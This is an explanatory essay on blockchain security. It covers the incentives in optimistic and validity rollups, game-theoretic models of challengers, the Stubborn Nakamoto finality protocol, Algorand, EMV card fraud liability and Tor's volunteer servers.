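In a validity rollup, the operator must attach a zero-knowledge proof that the new state root follows correctly from the old one and the latest payments. The contract can check this proof with far less work than repeating the payments, and it rejects any root without a valid proof. A false root therefore fails even if nobody is watching, however much the operator could gain from it. Alice doesn't have to wait for possible challenges, but the operator needs much more computing power to produce the proofs.

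Both kinds of rollup rely on the main ledger to set the order of their records, since a validity proof cannot show which of two valid histories is the accepted one. An optimistic rollup also needs Bob's challenge to reach the main ledger within seven days. If a coalition of Ethereum validators kept the challenge out for that long, a false root could be accepted.

### Whether anyone will bother to check

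In *On the Incentive Compatibility of Optimistic Blockchain Mechanisms*, Li asks whether challengers would check for false reports if everyone cared only about money. An operator gains π from a false report if nobody catches it and pays a penalty *T* if someone does. A challenger spends *c* on checking and earns a reward *t* for catching a false report. The designer sets *T* above π and *t* above *c*. Each cell below gives the operator's payoff, then the challenger's.

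| | Challenger checks | Challenger does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator lies | π − *T*, *t* − *c* | π, 0 |
| Operator tells the truth | 0, −*c* | 0, 0 |

If the operator never lied, the challenger would save money by not checking. But if nobody checked, the operator would lie. The only equilibrium is one in which both act at random. The operator lies with probability *c*/*t*, the challenger checks with probability π/*T*, and a false report gets through with probability

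(*c*/*t*)(1 − π/*T*).

Suppose a successful lie is worth 100, the penalty is 400, checking costs 1 and the reward is 200. The operator then lies 0.5 per cent of the time, the challenger checks 25 per cent of the time, and 0.375 per cent of all reports are false and go unchallenged. Doubling the penalty to 800 doesn't reduce lying. The challenger responds by checking only 12.5 per cent of the time, and undetected lies rise to 0.44 per cent of all reports. To reduce lying, the designer has to raise the reward or make checking cheaper.

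Recruiting more challengers does not help in this model either, because they share the reward, so each checks less often. With very many challengers, the chance of a lie rises from 0.5 to about 0.58 per cent. Li also claims that if there are enough challengers, none will check, but this does not follow from the model's payoffs, because if nobody else checked, a lone challenger would collect the whole reward.

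Challengers have more reason to check if they have their own money in the rollup. If a successful lie would cost the challenger 800, the operator lies with probability 1/(200 + 800), or 0.1 per cent. The Lightning network, a system for making payments outside Bitcoin's ledger, relies on the same self-interest. Azouvi, Hicks and Murdoch explain in *Incentives in Security Protocols* (2018) that two people lock up a deposit and record only their final balance on the ledger. If one publishes an outdated balance, the other can submit a message signed by the cheat and take the cheat's deposit. The victim has the most to lose and collects the reward, but still has to notice the fraud.

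Li also considers paying challengers for checking, whether or not they find anything. The network would plant errors to confirm that they had checked. Challengers would then always check and the operator would never lie, but someone would have to fund the payments. If the network funded them with new coins, everyone who held the currency would pay through inflation.

At an undetected lie rate of 0.375 per cent, an operator who faced the same choice every hour would commit about 33 successful frauds a year. Nobody has reported anything like this, and Li acknowledges that optimistic systems have so far seemed to work. One reason may be that some people check without expecting a reward. Li quotes Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, as assuming "at least one well behaved active Arbitrum validator". The makers of a program that looks for slashable offences on Ethereum describe running it as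 altruistic, and Ethereum's final rules dropped the special reward for whistleblowers.

L2BEAT likewise notes that a system of challenges needs at least one honest person to check the reports, and its standards require that at least five outsiders be able to challenge them. Relying on one honest person is still an assumption about people, but a much weaker one than assuming that most of them are honest. A company that recomputes every payment for its own business can check the reports at almost no extra cost. Li objects that users then have to trust that company, but if anyone may challenge, users need only one of many such companies to act. Li also worries that people who can be trusted with a modest sum may not resist a much larger one, and this concern is harder to answer.

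### How the two designs have performed

Most of the money in rollups still depends on someone being ready to challenge a false report. On 25 October 2026, Base and Arbitrum One, which both rely on such challenges, together held $25.1 billion of the $31.0 billion in Ethereum rollups, according to L2BEAT's *Value Secured*. Starknet and ZKsync Era, two validity rollups, held about $0.6 billion. These sums do not measure security, since people also choose a rollup for its fees and applications.

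Base, which the exchange Coinbase started, has begun to move away from the optimistic design. Succinct's *Base Adds ZK Proofs to Base Azul with SP1* explains that the older system gave challengers seven days. An upgrade in May 2026 added zero-knowledge proofs and results signed inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip. Either can support a report on its own, and if both agree, withdrawals can take as little as one day. Anyone may submit a zero-knowledge proof, which prevails if the two disagree. Base (2026) describes the upgrade as a step towards relying entirely on zero-knowledge proofs.

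An operator's motives can still matter in a validity rollup, because a validity proof stops the operator from stealing coins with a false report but does not force it to report anything. L2BEAT's *Risk Analysis* notes that only an approved operator can update Starknet's state root, so withdrawals freeze if that operator fails. ZKsync Era's operators can stop processing all requests that users send through the main ledger, though they cannot skip selected ones. Some validity rollups give users a way out. On Lighter, users can withdraw with a proof of their own if the operator ignores them for more than 14 days. Base and Arbitrum One let anyone propose a state root, and their users can force a payment through within 12 hours and one day respectively.

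Programming errors have affected both designs. In August 2022 thieves took about $190 million from Nomad, an optimistic system for moving coins between ledgers, after a faulty update made it accept unverified messages. In August 2024 the optimistic rollup OP Mainnet temporarily restricted its challenge system to approved participants after audits found bugs in it.

In November 2026 the validity rollup Scroll repaired a flaw in the program that checks its proofs. Scroll found no sign that anyone had exploited it, according to EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026). A month earlier, Succinct had fixed an error in SP1, the software that generates Base's proofs. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports that the error could have led one of SP1's verifiers to approve a proof of an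 invalid calculation. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a similar error that their AI auditor found in a library for OpenVM, another proof system.

The underlying mathematics may fail too. Researchers at the Ethereum Foundation have warned that BN254, an elliptic curve used in many zero-knowledge proofs, should be treated as insecure. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that Tornado Cash, a privacy service that relied on the curve, held about $491 million at the time. One researcher saw a "material chance" that a single forged proof could drain it. Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, so the foundation told users to withdraw their money. A rollup whose proofs use the same curve would face a similar danger unless it could replace those proofs.

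### A ledger that never reverses a payment

Rollups leave the choice between competing histories to the main ledger. In *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails*, Leshno, Pass and Shi (2024) propose a way to protect that ledger without relying on miners' motives. Their protocol, Stubborn Nakamoto, keeps Bitcoin's mining and lets anyone join or leave anonymously, but changes how each participant's computer, or node, decides that a payment is final.

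Let Δ be the longest time that a message can take to travel between honest nodes. A node follows these steps:

1. It provisionally approves a block once the block is a set number of blocks deep in the longest chain.
2. It waits for 2Δ. If it has seen no conflicting block that another honest node might have approved, it makes its own block final and never reverses it. Otherwise it halts.
3. It checks again 4Δ after the provisional approval and halts if it now finds such a conflict.

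Suppose Δ is one minute. Bob's node approves the block containing Alice's payment at 12:00 and makes it final at 12:02. If Carol's node had approved a conflicting block by 12:01, Bob's node would have detected it by 12:02 and halted. So if Carol's node approved a conflicting block, it did so after 12:01, more than a minute after Bob's node approved its block. But if Carol's node also makes its block final, then by the same reasoning Bob's node approved its block more than a minute after Carol's. These cannot both be true, so two honest nodes can never make conflicting blocks final.

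This proof makes no assumption about how many miners are honest, what they earn or what they want. It holds against an attacker with unlimited money and computing power who controls any number of other nodes. It does assume that the attacker cannot break the cryptography, that messages arrive within Δ, and that honest nodes pass on what they receive. Bob also has to run a node that follows the protocol, but he has good reason to, because it protects his own money.

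If Alice tries to double-spend after Bob has given her the car, stubborn nodes keep the payment, but in the basic version they halt when they see her conflicting chain. In another version, nodes that were online ignore Alice's late chain and carry on. Nodes that join later need outside help because they did not see which chain arrived first.

If an attacker cuts Bob's connection to everyone else, messages no longer arrive within Δ and the guarantee fails. The attacker can then show Bob a false chain. By Leshno and colleagues' formula, this would cost about $1.5 million, given a six-block waiting rule and Budish's figure of $250,000 a block. They note that proof of stake could make the attack much more expensive, because once Bob reconnected, the network could use the signatures on the false chain to punish the signers.

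### The price of refusing to go back

Stubborn Nakamoto still needs an honest majority to keep running. Let ρ be the attackers' share of the computing power and ν the average number of blocks found in a period of 2Δ. Leaving out a small safety margin, Leshno and colleagues' proof that new payments will go through requires

(1 − ρ)(1 − ν) > ρ.

If blocks appear every ten minutes and Δ is one minute, ν is 0.2 and attackers must hold less than about 44 per cent of the power. If Δ is ten seconds, the limit is about 49 per cent. Allowing more time for messages to arrive therefore protects people with slow connections but makes the network easier to halt.

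After a halt, people outside the protocol must help restart it. They choose any honest node and announce a new starting block that builds on everything this node had approved without a conflict. The other nodes continue from there. Leshno and colleagues prove that this procedure preserves every payment that an honest node had made final, and that the network will run normally again if honest miners regain their majority.

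They also prove that every open network with these guarantees needs such help. Suppose honest participants have built one history and an attacker has secretly built another with more computers. The attacker then reveals this history and behaves honestly afterward. A newcomer would see the same messages if the two groups had swapped roles, so no software rule can distinguish the honest group's history from the attacker's.

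Newcomers to Bitcoin already need outside information to distinguish it from Bitcoin Cash, a currency that split from it in 2017 and shares its early history. A proof-of-stake network could instead require existing validators to approve newcomers. But if enough of them stopped working, nobody could approve replacements and the network would stop permanently.

Leshno and colleagues argue that halting a financial ledger is better than reversing its payments, since a thief gains directly from deceiving Bob but not from a halt. An attacker who keeps halting the network also has to pay for blocks that users will discard. This should discourage thieves, but a hostile government or a trader with a short position might willingly pay for repeated halts. Stubborn Nakamoto would protect Bob's completed payments from such an attacker, but it would not ensure that Bob could make new ones.

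### Whether Bitcoin's users are its real protection

Leshno and colleagues believe that people outside the protocol already protect Bitcoin, and they doubt that mining rewards explain its safety. Like Budish, they find that an attack can have no net cost, because the attacker also collects the rewards. In their model, this is true however large the rewards are. They also find that an attacker could bribe small miners at a net cost close to zero, even if the attack would ruin those miners.

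Instead, they suggest that attackers expect Bitcoin's users to undo an attack. People who were online would see the attacker's blocks arrive long after the honest blocks they were meant to replace. Users could then tell their software to ignore the attacker's chain and return to the honest one. The attacker would have paid for the attack and gained nothing, so expecting this response might be enough to deter an attack.

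Ethereum's users made a similar repair in 2016, after a thief took millions of ether from an investment fund called The DAO by exploiting a fault in its smart contract. Most of the community adopted new software that returned the money. Those who objected kept the old ledger, which became Ethereum Classic. Leshno and colleagues point out that Ethereum Classic, which rejects such interventions, later suffered several majority attacks, while Ethereum had none.

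They call this comparison anecdotal, and it is weak evidence because Ethereum Classic was also much smaller and attackers could easily rent enough machines to overpower it. The DAO thief also never rewrote the ledger. The case does show that thousands of users can agree on a repair, as Bitcoin's users did when they fixed the 2010 bug that had created extra coins.

To undo an attack, users have to agree on the correct history, which is the problem the protocol was supposed to solve for them. Leshno and colleagues warn that an attacker might confuse the users as well as the software.

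In a more recent case, someone spent $20,200 on voting tokens and used them to take control of two applications holding $9.5 million on a disused network called Neutron. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the attacker got away with $1.8 million before the network stopped. Validators also paused the connected Cosmos Hub network for about 24 hours and moved 1.73 million of its coins from the attacker's wallet to one controlled by several validator companies. People who can recover stolen coins this way could also take coins from innocent people, so their motives matter too.

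### Whether a network can count on honesty

Most other protocols need an honest majority both to protect completed payments and to process new ones. Some need more than two thirds of participants to be honest. A designer who stops assuming that people are rational may therefore have to assume that most of them are honest.

The cryptographer Silvio Micali preferred to rely on honesty. At a conference in Malta in 2017, he presented Algorand, a proof-of-stake network that would tolerate up to a third of its participants being dishonest. When an audience member asked about incentives, he called them "the hardest thing to do", according to CoinDesk's *No Incentive?* He considered them a last resort because designers can hardly predict how people will profit from them. He argued that Bitcoin's inventor had probably never imagined that its rewards would lead to industrial mining pools. He also thought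 that people might not need payment for trivial calculations, and noted that many already check Bitcoin payments without reward.

Algorand uses cryptography to make its participants harder to corrupt. A private lottery selects a small group of coin holders for each voting step, and outsiders cannot tell who was selected until those people send their messages. By then it is too late to bribe them, because the next step will involve different people. But a briber could still sign up coin holders in advance, as the magnate described by Zhang and colleagues does.

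Buterin told CoinDesk that Ethereum put incentives "front and center" and focused on how much its participants could lose. He worried that without incentives, people would have no reason not to "be lazy and go offline". This objection applies even if no one is malicious, because a protocol that needs votes from two thirds of the stake can stop when too many honest people switch off their computers.

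Others at the conference disagreed about what existing networks showed. Vlad Zamfir, an Ethereum developer, did not believe that most people would be honest. Emin Gün Sirer, a computer scientist at Cornell, accepted that many people helped run Bitcoin without pay but thought it a mistake to conclude that any network could work without incentives. Charles Hoskinson, who ran the blockchain company IOHK, pointed to BitTorrent and to Folding@home, whose volunteers donate computing power for medical research. He thought that only launching such a network would settle the question.

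Algorand launched in 2019, and Micali had hoped people would run its nodes without pay. Its early rewards went to people who held coins or took part in governance votes, whether or not they ran a node. In January 2025 it began paying those who propose blocks, to attract more node operators and bring more coins into the voting on blocks.

This supports Buterin's concern about participation, but it does not show that Algorand needed payments to prevent attacks. The network still does not slash dishonest participants, so someone with a profitable outside bet would give up future rewards by attacking but would not lose a deposit. Algorand therefore uses incentives mainly to get people to take part and continues to rely on their honesty for security.

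### Verified identities and the law

A network can also require participants to prove who they are and give each person one vote, so that no one can gain control by buying most of the machines or coins. A briber could still pay the members, but courts could punish both sides. Ford and Böhme accept that rational members of such a network may stay honest.

Legal penalties are incentives too, but they do not depend on the currency's price. An investigator can also look for evidence of motives that the network's software cannot detect, such as the put options that helped police find the Dortmund bomber.

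Leshno and colleagues think the law already deters some attacks on open networks, because attackers usually have to cash out through exchanges that check their customers' identities. They cite cases of thieves returning what they stole, including about $600 million taken from the Poly Network in 2021. The concentration of mining in large companies may also help, because large miners are harder to bribe. But Leshno and colleagues point out that a network protected in these ways is less decentralised than its supporters claim.

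Someone also has to verify the identities, and whoever does can exclude unpopular users or accept false documents. The threat of prosecution will not deter a government that carries out the attack itself.

### Why card companies can rely on incentives

Card payments show how well incentives can work among participants who know one another and have signed contracts. Azouvi and colleagues studied EMV, the protocol behind most chip card payments. Much of the remaining fraud comes from choices that banks and shops make to save time or money. A bank may issue cheaper cards that cannot produce digital signatures and are therefore easier to clone. A shop may skip the PIN to serve customers faster, which makes stolen cards easier to use.

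The card industry charges lower fees for safer payments and makes whoever weakened the security pay for the resulting fraud. Suppose skipping the PIN saves a shop $1,000 a month in staff time but leads to $1,500 of fraud. If the bank covers the fraud, the shop will skip the PIN. If the shop covers it, asking for the PIN saves the shop $500 a month. The shop cannot avoid the bill by returning under another name, and a court or arbitrator can enforce the contract.

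These penalties still require evidence of who made which choice. Azouvi and colleagues found that EMV's messages show whether a payment should go ahead but often not who decided to weaken its security. Experts may struggle to work this out even when everyone involved is honest. Azouvi and colleagues recommend that protocols that rely on penalties produce clear evidence of how each decision was made, and that this evidence hold up even if some participants lie.

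### Tor's unpaid volunteers

Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, has operated for years without paying the people who run its servers. It passes each user's encrypted traffic through several servers, so that normally no single server can link the user to the website they are visiting. Azouvi and colleagues report that Tor had about four million users and 6,000 servers in January 2018. Researchers had proposed ways to pay the operators, but Tor had not adopted them.

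Azouvi and colleagues think payments might improve Tor's speed and security but could also have unexpected effects, as the nursery's fines did. Volunteers who run servers because they care about privacy might lose interest once the work became a poorly paid job, and might not return if the payments stopped.

A government or criminal can volunteer to run Tor servers to spy on users. Encryption limits what the operator of a single server can learn, but someone who controls both the first and last servers on a user's route may be able to match the traffic at both ends and identify the user. Tor therefore relies on a small group of trusted operators to maintain the list of servers and remove any they find to be malicious.
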